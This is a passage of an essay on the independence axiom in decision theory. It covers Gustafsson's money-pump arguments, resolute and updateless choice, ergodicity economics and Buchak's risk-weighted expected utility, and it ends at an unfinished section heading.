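Giving up Hammond's consequentialism while keeping the other conditions leaves limited room for rival theories. An agent might then treat a two-stage gamble differently from a single lottery with the same overall chances. Sarin and Wakker (1998) studied such agents when they use the same family of theories throughout a decision tree. These agents can depart from expected utility in at most one stage if their theories are rank-dependent, meaning that an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the others. The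 same limit applies to theories that keep the indifference lines in the probability triangle straight but not parallel.

Hammond has described the force of his theorem in different ways. In a 1996 review of his results, *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, he conceded that the arguments "do not really justify Bayesian rationality" and only showed that supporters of rival theories should explain how to choose in decision trees. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) goes further and concludes that preferences of the Allais type are irrational. The regrettable consequences in its title are those of mistakes the agent should have foreseen, not bad luck or feelings of regret. But the newer theorem has much the same conditions as the old one, and a person who rejects one of them has no reason to accept the conclusion, so the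 modest reading is more accurate.

### The Independence Money Pump

A conflict between Dana's plan and her later choice need not cost her money, but a money pump exploits it so that she loses some. The simplest pump works on a myopic agent, who assesses each choice as if it were the only one. Suppose Dana is myopic and holds ApC, so that she will receive $1 million if a die shows 1 to 4. A dealer offers to replace it with BpC for a dollar. She prefers BpC, so she pays. If the die then shows a 3, she has B, and the dealer offers to replace it with A for another dollar. She pays again and ends up with the million she would have had anyway, less $2. If the die shows a 5 instead, she wins nothing and has lost $1.

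*Money pumping*, an internet forum post, calls this kind of pump weak because the dealer needs a new lottery each time. An agent with cyclic preferences is open to a strong pump, which returns the agent to exactly the same position and can start again at once. The post also notes that a violator can look ahead and adjust. Sophisticated agents do this by backward induction, predicting their last choice first and working back from it. A sophisticated Dana would foresee swapping B back for A, so she would refuse because the first dollar would buy her nothing.

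Gustafsson therefore puts the fee at the beginning. In the Independence Money Pump, Dana holds BpC, and the dealer offers to leave her alone for a dollar. If she refuses and the die shows 1 to 4, the dealer will offer to replace B with A free of charge. She works backwards:

1. If the die showed 1 to 4, she would be choosing between A and B, and would swap B for A.
2. Refusing to pay therefore gives her $1 million if the die shows 1 to 4 and nothing otherwise, which is ApC.
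3. Paying gives her BpC less a dollar. She prefers BpC to ApC by more than a dollar, so she pays.

The table shows what she receives in each case. The coin settles B's even chance of $3 million.

| What Dana does | Die shows 1 to 4, coin heads | Die shows 1 to 4, coin tails | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the dollar | $2,999,999 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Refuses, then keeps B | $3,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
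| Refuses, then swaps B for A | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Paying leaves her a dollar worse off in every column than refusing and keeping B. She has paid for BpC knowing that she already held it and could have kept it for free, and the dealer gave up nothing.

A myopic Dana would escape this pump. She would see no point in paying for something she already had, and would then swap B for A for free. She would end up with ApC, which she ranked below BpC at the start, but she would not have paid for it. A naive agent, who adopts the best plan without asking whether they will carry it out, would also escape. But the dealer's earlier scheme would work on both of them, so a dealer who knows how Dana makes decisions can choose a pump that works on her.

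The sophisticated Dana pays to avoid an offer she would like. Something similar can happen without a dealer. Suppose she must choose between A and B, either before or after a die is rolled, and will receive her choice if the die shows 1 to 4 and C otherwise. If she waits, she will take A, which gives her ApC overall, but by choosing before the roll she can have BpC, which she prefers. So she would rather decide without seeing the die, even though seeing it is free. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that every violation of independence leads to some situation in which the agent avoids information.

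### A separate pump for Allais and Ellsberg

Dana's pump relies on her preference for A over B. In Allais's problem, the corresponding choice is between a sure million and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million, and nobody asks people about that choice. Someone could be indifferent between those two options and still have the usual Allais preferences. Gustafsson's Constant-Outcomes Money Pump therefore uses only the two preferences that people report.

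Suppose a coin toss will give a person one of the two lotteries that most people reject in Allais's problem. After the toss, a dealer will offer to replace that lottery with its more popular alternative for $2.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery the person holds | 11 per cent chance of $1M | Gamble on $5M |
| Lottery on offer for $2 | 10 per cent chance of $5M | Sure million |

A person with the usual preferences would accept either offer. Before the toss, though, the two rows give the same chances: 5 per cent for $5 million, 50 per cent for $1 million and 45 per cent for nothing. The person can therefore foresee paying $2 for the chances they already have. If the dealer offers to go away for $1 before the toss, they should accept, and so pay $1 for a position they could have kept for free.

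The last step requires a dominance principle that Dana's pump does not need. The principle requires an agent to prefer one lottery to another if their outcomes can be put into pairs with equal probabilities and the first lottery has the better outcome in every pair. Here it means the agent must prefer losing $1 to losing $2 when the chances of the prizes are the same.

*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020), which gives an earlier version of the argument, presents the principle as acceptable even to people who dislike risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends the Allais preferences, accepts a stronger principle. Each of the usual Allais preferences satisfies the principle when taken alone, so one can accept it without simply assuming that they are irrational. But the paired outcomes may fall on different tickets, so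 people who care what the other lottery would have paid on the same ticket could reject the principle.

The money pump for Ellsberg's urn develops Raiffa's example, in which Ann has a more popular bet than Bob whichever way a coin lands. If Bob has the usual Ellsberg preferences, he would pay $2 after the toss to exchange his bet for Ann's. Before the toss, their plans are equally good, so he would pay $1 to avoid the later $2 exchange. The pump does not require Raiffa's assumption about preferences before the toss, but it does require that Bob's choice after the toss depend only on the bets still available to him.

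### What each argument assumes

Both pumps have six premises:

- Backward induction: the agent predicts their later choices and takes them into account.
- Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- Separability: a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach.
- A margin for every preference: if an agent prefers one lottery to another, they would still prefer it after paying some small enough fee.
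- Possibility: the situation that the tree describes could arise.
- No luck in rationality: preferences are irrational if they force the agent to act irrationally in any possible situation.

Some versions of independence need more:

| Version of independence | Preferences it rules out | Further premises |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | A over B, but BpC over ApC | None |
| For constant outcomes | The usual Allais and Ellsberg preferences | The dominance principle for paired outcomes |
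| Strong | Also A over B, with indifference between ApC and BpC | Completeness, transitivity and a stronger dominance principle |
| Two-way | Also indifference between A and B, but ApC over BpC | The same as for the strong version, and that paying a fee always makes a lottery worse |

For the strong version, suppose an agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between ApC and BpC. Let A′ be A minus a fee small enough that the agent still prefers A′ to B. A′pC is worse than ApC by dominance, and so worse than BpC by transitivity. The agent therefore prefers A′ to B but BpC to A′pC. This is the same pattern as Dana's, so the same pump applies.

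Completeness excludes an agent who prefers A to B but cannot compare ApC with BpC. In 2020 Gustafsson doubted that a money-pump argument could show that rationality requires completeness. He offers one in *Money-Pump Arguments*, but it relies on several extra premises. His argument for transitivity also depends on completeness. So if the argument for completeness fails, his defence of the strong version and his case for expected utility fail too. The pumps against Dana's preferences and the usual Allais and Ellsberg preferences would be unaffected.

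Backward induction is controversial because it often assumes that agents will trust their own rationality even after they have made an irrational choice. The pumps avoid this problem by putting the fee first, so the argument never relies on what Dana would do after an irrational choice. Suppose it is not irrational for her to refuse the dealer's first offer. Then if the die shows 1 to 4, she is still rational and can expect to swap B for A. But then refusing gives her ApC, which she likes less than paying, so refusing is irrational after all.

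Unexploitability raises a harder problem. Dana pays because she expects not to keep B, yet her payment counts as irrational because she could have kept it. Critics may object that she could not have kept it, since she cannot control what she will do after the roll. Gustafsson counts a plan as available if the agent could follow it intentionally. In this sense Dana could have kept B, but only by choosing against her preference after the roll, which he also considers irrational. He agrees that paying is reasonable given her preferences, and blames the preferences for putting her in that position. The argument is most convincing to people who already think that a rational agent should never have to choose between paying and acting against her own preference.

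A defender of Dana can reject separability. Dana preferred BpC when she risked getting nothing whichever option she chose. After the roll, she may think this risk still counts, just as the mother thinks it matters that the disappointed child has already had a chance. She would then keep B and have no reason to pay the dealer. Someone who practises resolute choice would also keep B, because they follow their plan even where they would otherwise choose differently.

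*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a critic's notes on Gustafsson's book, rejects separability for a more general reason. The critic holds that in some problems an agent does better by also considering branches of the tree it can no longer reach. If so, all of Gustafsson's money pumps fail, because they depend on separability. But doing better in some problems does not show that past risks matter in Dana's problem, and a defender of her preferences still has to explain why they should matter there.

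The critic also asks whether a dealer can always construct the required tree. Someone who pays to move from one city to another and back may simply enjoy travelling, even though the pattern resembles a money pump. Gustafsson acknowledges that the tree's possibility is a substantial assumption. It may fail, for example, when an outcome includes regret at turning down a sure million.

The premise that every preference has a margin fails for an agent who uses some considerations only to break ties. Such an agent may prefer a red ticket to a blue one with the same prizes, but would not pay a cent to trade blue for red. If the agent violates independence only when breaking ties, the dealer cannot charge a fee.

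Gustafsson has a version of the argument against the weak violation that needs no fee. It uses the tree in which Dana chooses between A and B after the die shows 1 to 4. He assumes that a rational agent never follows a plan when another available plan leads to something they prefer. Before the roll, this rules out the plan to choose A, and at the decision node it rules out choosing B, so Dana breaks the rule whatever she does. This version has fewer premises, but it gives up the most persuasive part of the pump, that Dana ends up worse off in every case.

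### Rare traps

In *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, the economist Jerry Green (1987) worked out when an outsider can exploit someone who violates independence. In his model, the outsider offers the agent a series of exchanges as chance events unfold, and the agent accepts each one that is at least as good as what they hold. If the agent's initial wealth is uncertain and the outsider can observe how it turns out, every violator is exploitable from some starting position, meaning that the outsider never loses money and sometimes gains. However, dealers who know someone's preferences and offer them carefully designed trades are rare.

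If the agent instead starts with a sure amount, the outsider can exploit only agents who sometimes prefer a mixture to both of its parts. The mother with one treat is an example, if she cares only about the chances that remain. She would pay a penny to toss the coin rather than hand the treat to either child. Once the coin had landed, she would again prefer a toss to handing over the treat, and would pay another penny. Bradley and Stefánsson observe in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that most debates about dynamic inconsistency have concerned attitudes to risk and unknown odds, but that similar considerations apply to preferences for fairness.

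For violators who never prefer a mixture to both of its parts, Green thinks the argument has force only if there is reason to expect the dangerous starting positions to occur. Dana's pump, for example, starts with her holding a lottery. If people seldom hold such lotteries while facing such offers, violating independence may do them no harm in practice.

Gustafsson replies that the probability of meeting a dealer is irrelevant. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he criticizes the structure of the agent's preferences and does not try to show that violating an axiom is likely to have bad effects. If two people have the same preferences and only one of them meets a dealer, it would be strange to call only that person irrational. The premise that there is no luck in rationality supports this reply.

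The reply is reasonable, but it changes the role of the lost money in the argument. If rarity does not matter, the fee cannot be what makes Dana irrational. It is only a sign that her preference before the roll conflicts with her preference after it. Someone who sees nothing wrong with that conflict could accept every step of the pump and still conclude only that Dana should stay away from dealers.

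Wakker's result is a better answer to people who care about practical effects. An agent can face a choice between deciding now and deciding after learning more without meeting a dealer, as when a doctor offers a test before treatment or a buyer can inspect a house before making an offer. If violators sometimes pay to avoid free information, they may run into trouble in more ordinary situations than the money pumps suggest. But this argument also assumes that the agent will choose by separability once the information arrives.

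### Any violation, however small

The fee in a money pump can be as small as the dealer likes, so the argument applies equally to large and small violations. Suppose an agent values each lottery at its average payout in dollars, but adds one cent for anything certain. This agent values a sure $50 at $50.01 and an even chance of $100.01 at $50.005, so they prefer the sure $50. If each option instead has only an even chance of coming about, and the agent otherwise gets nothing, the values become $25 and $25.0025, and the preference reverses. The agent would pay a tenth of a cent to keep the second mixture, and a dealer could exploit them with the same tree as Dana.

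Measured in money, this agent is never more than a cent away from expected utility, yet the argument applies to them just as it does to Dana. Measuring in probabilities or counting violations would make no difference, because one possible situation is enough for the argument to apply. A sequential argument can, however, have an approximate conclusion. Border and Segal (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*, show that even with a looser notion of dynamic consistency, smoothly varying preferences come arbitrarily close to expected utility after an unlikely event.

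*Money pumping* proves that, given the other axioms, an agent is immune to weak pumps if and only if they satisfy independence, so even a small violation leaves them vulnerable. The paper opens with the claim that people are vulnerable "only to the extent to which" they deviate from the axioms, but the proof does not measure how far anyone deviates or how much they stand to lose.

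## Whether sticking to a plan rescues the violator

Dana pays the dealer because she expects that, if the die shows 1 to 4, she will swap her even chance of $3 million for a sure million. If she could trust herself to keep the gamble, she would refuse the first offer and go into the roll with BpC, having paid nothing. Mark Machina in 1989 and Edward McClennen in 1990 defended agents who do this. They give up separability, so Dana's choice after the roll may depend on outcomes that can no longer happen.

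### Resolute choice

Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, explains the idea with Hammond's example of an addictive drug. A person would most like to take the drug for a while and stop before it does any harm. Never starting is second best, and addiction is worst. But anyone who starts will soon prefer to continue. A myopic person starts and becomes an addict. A sophisticated person foresees this and never starts. A resolute person starts but stops as planned, despite wanting to continue.

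McClennen developed this third way of choosing in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent picks the plan that looks best at the start and treats her later choices as already settled by it. Dana prefers refusing the dealer and keeping the gamble to her other two plans, so she adopts that one. When the die shows a 3 and the dealer offers her the million, she declines because that was the plan, and the dealer collects nothing.

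According to the dissertation *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?*, McClennen questioned two premises of the exploitation arguments, separability and plan reduction. Plan reduction allows an agent to rank plans by the lotteries they lead to. The resolute Dana relies on it when she compares her three plans, so she gives up separability.

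### Risks already borne

Machina's paper, *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends the same behaviour without requiring Dana to resist anything. Machina argued that separability is the wrong principle for agents whose preferences were never separable, and compared past risks with past consumption. What someone wants for dinner may depend on what they had for lunch, even though lunch is over. In the same way, a risk that Dana has already borne may still affect what she prefers now. Asking what she would choose if the tree began at the decision node leaves out that risk, like asking someone who has just eaten what they would order on an empty stomach.

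To see how this stops the money pump, suppose Dana values a lottery at its average payout in millions of dollars, plus 0.6 if there is no chance of ending up with nothing.

| What Dana counts after the roll | The sure million | The even chance of $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Only what can still happen | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Also the one-in-three risk she has come through | 0.67 | 1.00 |

If she looks only at what can still happen, she swaps. If she still counts the earlier risk, she is in effect comparing ApC with BpC, so she keeps the gamble, and because she knows this in advance, she has no reason to pay the dealer.

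Lotito describes Machina's and McClennen's solutions as similar but formally different. Both lead Dana to keep the gamble. On Lotito's account, a resolute agent sticks to the plan even when they would prefer a different choice at the time. Machina's Dana does what she prefers, given the risk she has run.

### Six ways of being resolute

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson asks how adopting a plan is supposed to affect an agent. He finds six answers in the literature and rejects them all. He discusses these answers mainly in connection with cyclic preferences, but they apply to Dana too.

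The first is the counter-preferential approach, on which Dana still prefers the million after the roll but keeps the gamble anyway. Gustafsson replies that Dana's preferences already cover everything she cares about, so if she prefers the million all things considered, choosing the gamble is irrational. A defender might say the plan has served her well, since without it she would have paid the dollar. Gustafsson accepts that this could be a good reason to adopt the plan. But once the die has landed, her only choice is between the gamble and a million dollars, and she prefers the million.

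On the revision approach, adopting the plan changes Dana's preferences, so that after the roll she really prefers the gamble. This stops the dealer, but Gustafsson remarks that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". The argument targeted her original preferences, and she escaped only by giving them up. He also points out that changing one's preferences is a further option, which the tree should show if Dana has it. She doesn't have it in the original tree, and if we add it, we can make it so costly that she would rather pay the dealer.

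On the constraint approach, Dana cannot take the million once she has adopted her plan. Gustafsson finds this implausible, because people who have made a plan can still depart from it, even if they never do. Binding oneself is also an extra option, so the point about the tree applies here too.

On the second-order approach, Dana still prefers the million to the gamble, but she also has a preference for being steadfast, and acts on that. Gustafsson answers that if she cares about steadfastness, it belongs among her overall preferences, which are the ones the axioms apply to. This leads to the fine-grained approach, which makes keeping to the plan part of the outcome. After the roll, Dana chooses between "the gamble, having kept to my plan" and "the million, having broken it". Gustafsson objects that whatever reasons she had for the plan have lapsed, and that having once adopted it gives her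 no reason to follow it now. He says the same about a wish not to be exploited, because once an agent can no longer keep something for free, the lost opportunity is a sunk cost.

This reply is less convincing than the others. Many people take pride in keeping their resolutions, and that pride is as real as the regret of someone who turned down a sure million. Gustafsson acknowledges that he is restricting what people may rationally care about, which a purely formal decision theory would not do. To be strong enough, though, Dana's pride in sticking to the plan would have to be worth $100,000, because in the table she values the million at 0.1 more than the gamble.

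A small violator can stick to a plan out of pride much more easily than a large one. The agent who adds one cent to the value of anything certain values the sure $50 only half a cent more than the gamble after the chance event, so half a cent's worth of pride is enough to keep them to their plan. However, once the outcomes include the pride, the agent may no longer be violating independence at all.

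On the last approach, the conservative one, an agent follows a plan unless they prefer not to. This doesn't help Dana, who prefers the million, but it could help an agent who cannot compare two options and lets an earlier plan decide between them. If rationality required letting the plan decide, Gustafsson's argument for completeness would fail, and his argument for the strong version of independence would fail with it. He replies that when an agent doesn't prefer following the plan, it is hard to see what would be irrational about departing from it. That seems right, since letting the plan decide may be sensible without being required.

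### Which preference counts after the roll

The main objection to resolute choice combines the first two replies. Resolute agents either act against their preferences at the moment of choice, which seems irrational, or have changed their preferences, in which case nobody has defended the original ones. The philosopher Elliott Thornley made this objection in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, which Ihor Kendiukhov posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026.

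The dilemma assumes that Dana's original preferences favour the million after the roll. We know only that she prefers a sure million to an even chance of $3 million when someone offers her that choice on its own. We need separability to conclude that she has the same preference after surviving a one-in-three risk of nothing. Machina's Dana never had that preference. She preferred BpC to ApC from the beginning and acts on that preference when she keeps the gamble, so she neither acts against her preferences nor changes them.

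However, the dilemma works without separability against the resolute agent Lotito describes. That agent admits to preferring the million at the time of choice, so the objection needs only the premise that people should choose what they prefer, all things considered. Someone who defends violators by appealing to their preferences can hardly reject that premise.

Another commenter on Kendiukhov's post argues that an agent who gives up separability loses out, because they turn down an option that would satisfy their preferences better. This is true of Lotito's resolute agent, but it begs the question against Machina's Dana, who thinks that keeping the gamble satisfies her preferences better.

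Gustafsson can still reply that it is irrational to care about a risk that is over. That reply is a claim about what people may care about rather than a dilemma, and it is more plausible in some cases than in others. It is implausible in the case of the mother with one treat. She doesn't toss the coin again because the losing child has already had a chance, and that reason is as good after the toss as before it.

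Dana, by contrast, wants to avoid the risk of getting nothing, and goes for the larger prize only when neither option is safe. Once the die has shown a 3, taking the million removes the risk entirely, so her reason for wanting it applies in full. To keep the gamble, she would have to think that safety is worth less because she was at risk a minute ago. Someone might feel that way, but it isn't the reason people usually give for Allais's choices. Taking the million also spares her possible regret, since if she keeps the gamble and loses, she will know that she turned down a sure million. Machina's defence is therefore much better for people who care about fairness than for people who care about certainty.

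Defenders of either view also have to say where a decision problem begins. One of Kendiukhov's commenters dislikes resolute choice because it depends on when the agent fixed a strategy. Suppose Dana's brother has the same preferences and comes in just after the roll, when the dealer offers him the same choice between A and B. He has no plan to follow, so he takes the million, while the resolute Dana keeps the gamble. Machina has a similar difficulty, because Dana has run many risks in her life and he needs to explain which of them still count.

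### Choosing a whole policy

Some decision theorists on LessWrong reject separability for reasons unrelated to risk aversion. They think an agent should choose a policy that specifies what to do after every possible observation, then carry it out without reconsidering. They call such an agent updateless because it doesn't discard the possibilities that an observation has ruled out.

An early step was Wei Dai's *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009). Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about who, where or when one is, not about what the world is like. In a comment on Kendiukhov's post, Dai recalls pointing out that this kind of uncertainty does not satisfy independence. In the 2009 discussion, Vladimir Nesov extended the point to other kinds of uncertainty, and two months later Dai wrote up updateless decision theory.

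Indexical uncertainty is different. Suppose a machine copies a person and puts the two copies in separate rooms, and neither copy knows which room it is in. If the copy in the first room gets a left shoe, it is better for the copy in the second room to get a right shoe than another left one, because the copies can meet later and have a matching pair. The argument from mutually exclusive outcomes, which Samuelson found convincing, fails here because both outcomes happen, even though each copy may treat the two rooms as equally likely, like two outcomes of a lottery. This exception is genuine, but it doesn't help Dana, because her die can land only one way.

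The mathematician Scott Garrabrant made a more general criticism in a 2022 comment under *why the focus on expected utility maximisers*. As far as he knew, all the arguments for utility assume that agents who learn something stop caring about the possibilities in which they would have learned something else. He added that reflectively stable agents, meaning agents that would not want to change how they make decisions, keep caring about them.

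An example that decision theorists call counterfactual mugging shows why such an agent might go on caring. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. When the coin has landed tails, paying brings the agent nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth

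0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

on average, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that could rewrite its own decision procedure would therefore make itself pay.

An agent can prefer to keep the $100 after tails, yet prefer the policy of paying while heads is still possible, without violating independence. The axiom applies only if both options have the same third outcome mixed in. Here the outcomes on heads differ, because an agent that would have paid gets $10,000 and one that would have refused gets nothing. An agent that maximises its average winnings over policies will pay, and it satisfies independence. A commenter on Kendiukhov's post makes the same point in general terms, writing that an agent that looks like a violator in a single act "still obeys independence when choosing a policy".

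Choosing whole policies doesn't force an agent to obey independence either. Dana could rank her policies by the lotteries they lead to, put the policy that leads to BpC first, and carry it out. She gets nothing on a 5 or a 6 whatever she does, so in her case the third outcome really is the same, and she violates the axiom even at the level of policies. If Garrabrant is right, she has a defence against the money pump. But she still needs a reason to prefer BpC to ApC while preferring A to B, and updatelessness doesn't provide one.

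Benja Fallenstein defended independence for an agent of this kind in the 2012 post *Why You Must Maximize Expected Utility*. She imagined a perfect reasoner choosing among complete plans on someone's behalf. She argued that if one result of an experiment would make a course of action look more attractive, and the other result would make it look no less attractive, then it should already look more attractive. Kendiukhov accepts the argument for a reasoner who surveys every possible history at once, and objects only that real agents exist in time.

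He concedes too much. Machina's Dana can accept Fallenstein's rule and still violate independence. If the die shows 1 to 4, the plan to take the million does not look more attractive to her, because she still counts the risk she has run. The rule leads to independence only if we again assume separability, which here means that a plan's attractiveness after the news depends only on what can still happen.

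### Ergodicity economics

Kendiukhov's own example of a rational violator comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters that replaces the usual average over possible outcomes with an average over time. Suppose a person bets on a fair coin, gaining 50 per cent of their stake on heads and losing 40 per cent of it on tails. The average result is a gain of 5 per cent of the stake. But if they stake all their wealth every time, a head and a tail multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so they lose about 5 per cent per toss in the long run. The fixed fraction that gives the fastest long-run growth is a quarter of their wealth. A head and a tail then multiply their wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so it grows by about 0.6 per cent per toss.

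The programme recommends maximising this long-run growth rate. When gains and losses multiply, that means maximising the average logarithm of wealth. When they add up, as with a series of bets for fixed sums, it means maximising average wealth. Kendiukhov concludes that the agent violates independence, because its utility function depends on the process it faces. He also concludes that the agent is resolute and nobody can exploit it, because it judges its whole path through time and then sticks to its strategy. On the same basis, he answers Thornley's dilemma by arguing that the agent always prefers the strategy with the fastest growth, so it never acts against its preference or changes it.

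Several commenters doubt that there is any violation. An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth would also stake a quarter of its wealth on the coin, and it satisfies independence because it maximises expected utility. Its utility function stays the same even when its stakes change with the circumstances. A comment under *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* similarly objects that most defences of ergodicity economics are only arguments against risk-neutral utility. Matt Ford, an economics researcher at Oxford, adds that much of the work wrongly treats expected utility as applying only to static problems.

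Kendiukhov correctly replies that the two agents choose differently when gains and losses add to wealth rather than multiply it. Suppose a bet offers an even chance of winning $600 or losing $500. It gains $50 on average, so an agent following ergodicity economics would accept it. A person with $1,000 who maximises expected log wealth would refuse, because a win would multiply their wealth by 1.6 and a loss by 0.5, and the product, 0.8, is less than 1. With $100,000 they would accept. One commenter therefore argues that the two rules nearly agree when bets are small, and that the log rule is better when bets are large, because a risk-neutral person may soon be ruined. In this example, two losses in a row would ruin someone who started with $1,000.

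But disagreeing with log utility does not by itself violate independence, since a person who maximises average wealth also satisfies the axiom. To show a violation, Kendiukhov needs a single pair of options whose ranking depends on which third outcome is mixed into both, and he describes one in reply to the commenters. If the third outcome contains a process in which wealth multiplies, the agent evaluates the whole problem with the logarithm and prefers A, but if it contains one in which wealth adds up, the agent uses average wealth and prefers B. Another commenter doubts that the theory can rank such mixed problems, because no single function suits both processes.

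The post's treatment of Ellsberg's urn doesn't supply a violation either. Kendiukhov argues that when the chance p of winning is unknown, the average growth rate is lower than it would be if p were known to equal its average. For a bettor who stakes a fraction f of their wealth at even odds, he gives the growth rate as

p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

and says that its graph against p curves downwards. In fact the graph is a straight line. For any fixed stake, averaging over the possible urns gives exactly the growth rate for the average urn, so the bettor has no reason to avoid the unknown odds. Knowing the true proportions would help them choose a better stake, but an agent with log utility would value that knowledge as well.

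That leaves the mixed problem. Suppose the theory can rank it as Kendiukhov describes, so that the agent violates independence. A coin toss then rules out the shared branch, and the agent must choose between A and B. From now on its growth rate depends only on the process it faces, so if it wants its wealth to grow as fast as possible, it should recalculate. As one commenter points out, Kendiukhov never gives a case in which recalculating would favour a different choice and the agent sticks to its strategy anyway. If the agent recalculates, a dealer can exploit it as he exploited Dana. If it keeps its original strategy, it needs some reason to care about a process that can no longer happen, and the aim of maximising growth doesn't give it one.

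## Theories of rational choice without independence

Anyone who violates independence on principle needs a general rule for ranking lotteries, because sticking to a plan does not explain why the plan was good. Economists and psychologists have proposed many such rules since the 1970s, mostly to describe how people behave. Lara Buchak, the philosopher who defends the Allais preferences, proposed her rule as a standard of rationality in *Risk and Rationality* (2013).

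### Risk-weighted expected utility

In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) introduces her rule with a choice between a risky start-up and a dull but stable job. The stable job has a utility of 4. The start-up has a 0.2 chance of failing (utility 1), a 0.5 chance of moderate success (utility 4), a 0.29 chance of great success (utility 6) and a 0.01 chance of amazing success (utility 7). Its expected utility is 4.01, so someone who maximises expected utility will narrowly prefer it.

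The same figure can be reached by adding up improvements. The person is certain to get at least 1, has a 0.8 chance of at least 3 more, a 0.3 chance of at least another 2, and a 0.01 chance of 1 more after that:

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

Buchak changes only the weights. She multiplies each improvement by r(p) instead of p, where p is the chance of getting at least that much and r is a function that describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², the start-up is worth

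1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10,

and the person takes the stable job. Someone bolder, with r(p) = √p, values the start-up at 4.88 and joins it.

In general, put the outcomes x₁ to xₙ in order from worst to best, and let Pᵢ be the chance of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility of the lottery is

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

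The function r must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never decrease as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula is expected utility. An agent with r(p) = p² values a lottery at the average utility of the worse of two independent draws from it, because if one draw has probability p of reaching a given level, both reach it with probability p².

Suppose that in Allais's lotteries, winning nothing has utility 0, winning $1 million has utility 1, and winning $5 million has utility 2. Let q be the chance of winning at least $1 million and s the chance of winning $5 million. Expected utility is then q + s, and the risk-weighted value with the squared function is q² + s².

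| Lottery | q | s | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0000 |
| Gamble on $5 million | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 11 per cent chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| 10 per cent chance of $5 million | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

The agent takes the sure million and the 10 per cent chance of $5 million, as most people do. Raising the chance of at least $1 million from 99 to 100 per cent adds 0.0199 to the value, while raising it from 10 to 11 per cent adds only 0.0021. With the squared function, the agent shows the Allais pattern only if $5 million has a utility between 1.21 and 2.99. If utility were proportional to money, $5 million would have a utility of 5, and the agent would choose the chance of $5 million both times.

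The squared function cannot produce the common-ratio choices, or Dana's preferences, whatever the utilities, because cutting both chances to a quarter cuts both weights to a sixteenth and leaves the ranking unchanged. Another function, r(p) = (p + p²)/2, can produce them. If utility is proportional to money, it ranks a sure $3,000 above an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 (3,000 to 2,880), but a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 below a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 (469 to 480).

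### Is averaging the only rational strategy?

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak treats decision theory as an account of how to take the means to one's ends. Utilities measure how much an agent cares about each end, and probabilities measure how likely each act is to achieve it. She argues that an agent choosing between something fairly good for certain and a chance of something much better must also decide how much a guarantee matters compared with the chance of doing better. Expected utility theory requires every agent to go by probability-weighted average utility. Buchak thinks agents may settle this tradeoff differently, just as they may want different things.

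She compares Alice and Bob, who would both rather have $50 than an even chance of $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but prefers not to risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory can explain each preference only if the second $50 adds less utility than the first, which is true of Alice but seems false of Bob.

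This explanation also has strange consequences for larger bets. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if an expected utility maximiser refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they are, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. An agent with r(p) = p² and utility proportional to money refuses the small bet but accepts the large one once the possible gain exceeds $3,000.

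Buchak replaces independence with a weaker condition, which requires exchange rates between events to stay constant only among bets that rank the events in the same order. For example, take an agent whose utility is proportional to money and who gives an even chance a weight of one third. If a bet on a coin toss pays less on heads than on tails, an extra $10 on heads exactly makes up for $20 less on tails. If heads already pays more, the same exchange takes money from the worse result, and the agent refuses it. The agent values $100 on heads and $70 on tails at $80, but $110 on heads and $50 on tails at only $70. Expected utility theory does not let the order of the results matter in this way.

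A further axiom ensures that the agent always prefers to have the better prize on the more probable event. The cautious agent therefore has stable beliefs and values. They care more about what happens if things go badly, but they don't think bad results are more likely.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that violators must be confused, but it does not show that averaging is optional. Buchak says that defenders of expected utility must explain why everyone should adopt their strategy, but the sequential arguments were an attempt to do that, and they still apply to her agents.

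Buchak's theory also suggests a measure of how far an agent departs from expected utility, namely the largest gap between r(p) and p. If utilities run from 0 to 1, the risk-weighted value of a lottery never differs from its expected utility by more than this gap. The gap is 0.25 when r(p) = p² and about 0.035 when r(p) = p^1.1. But her argument permits both functions for the same reason, so it gives no grounds for judging a slight violation more leniently than a large one.

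### Objections from Pettigrew and Briggs

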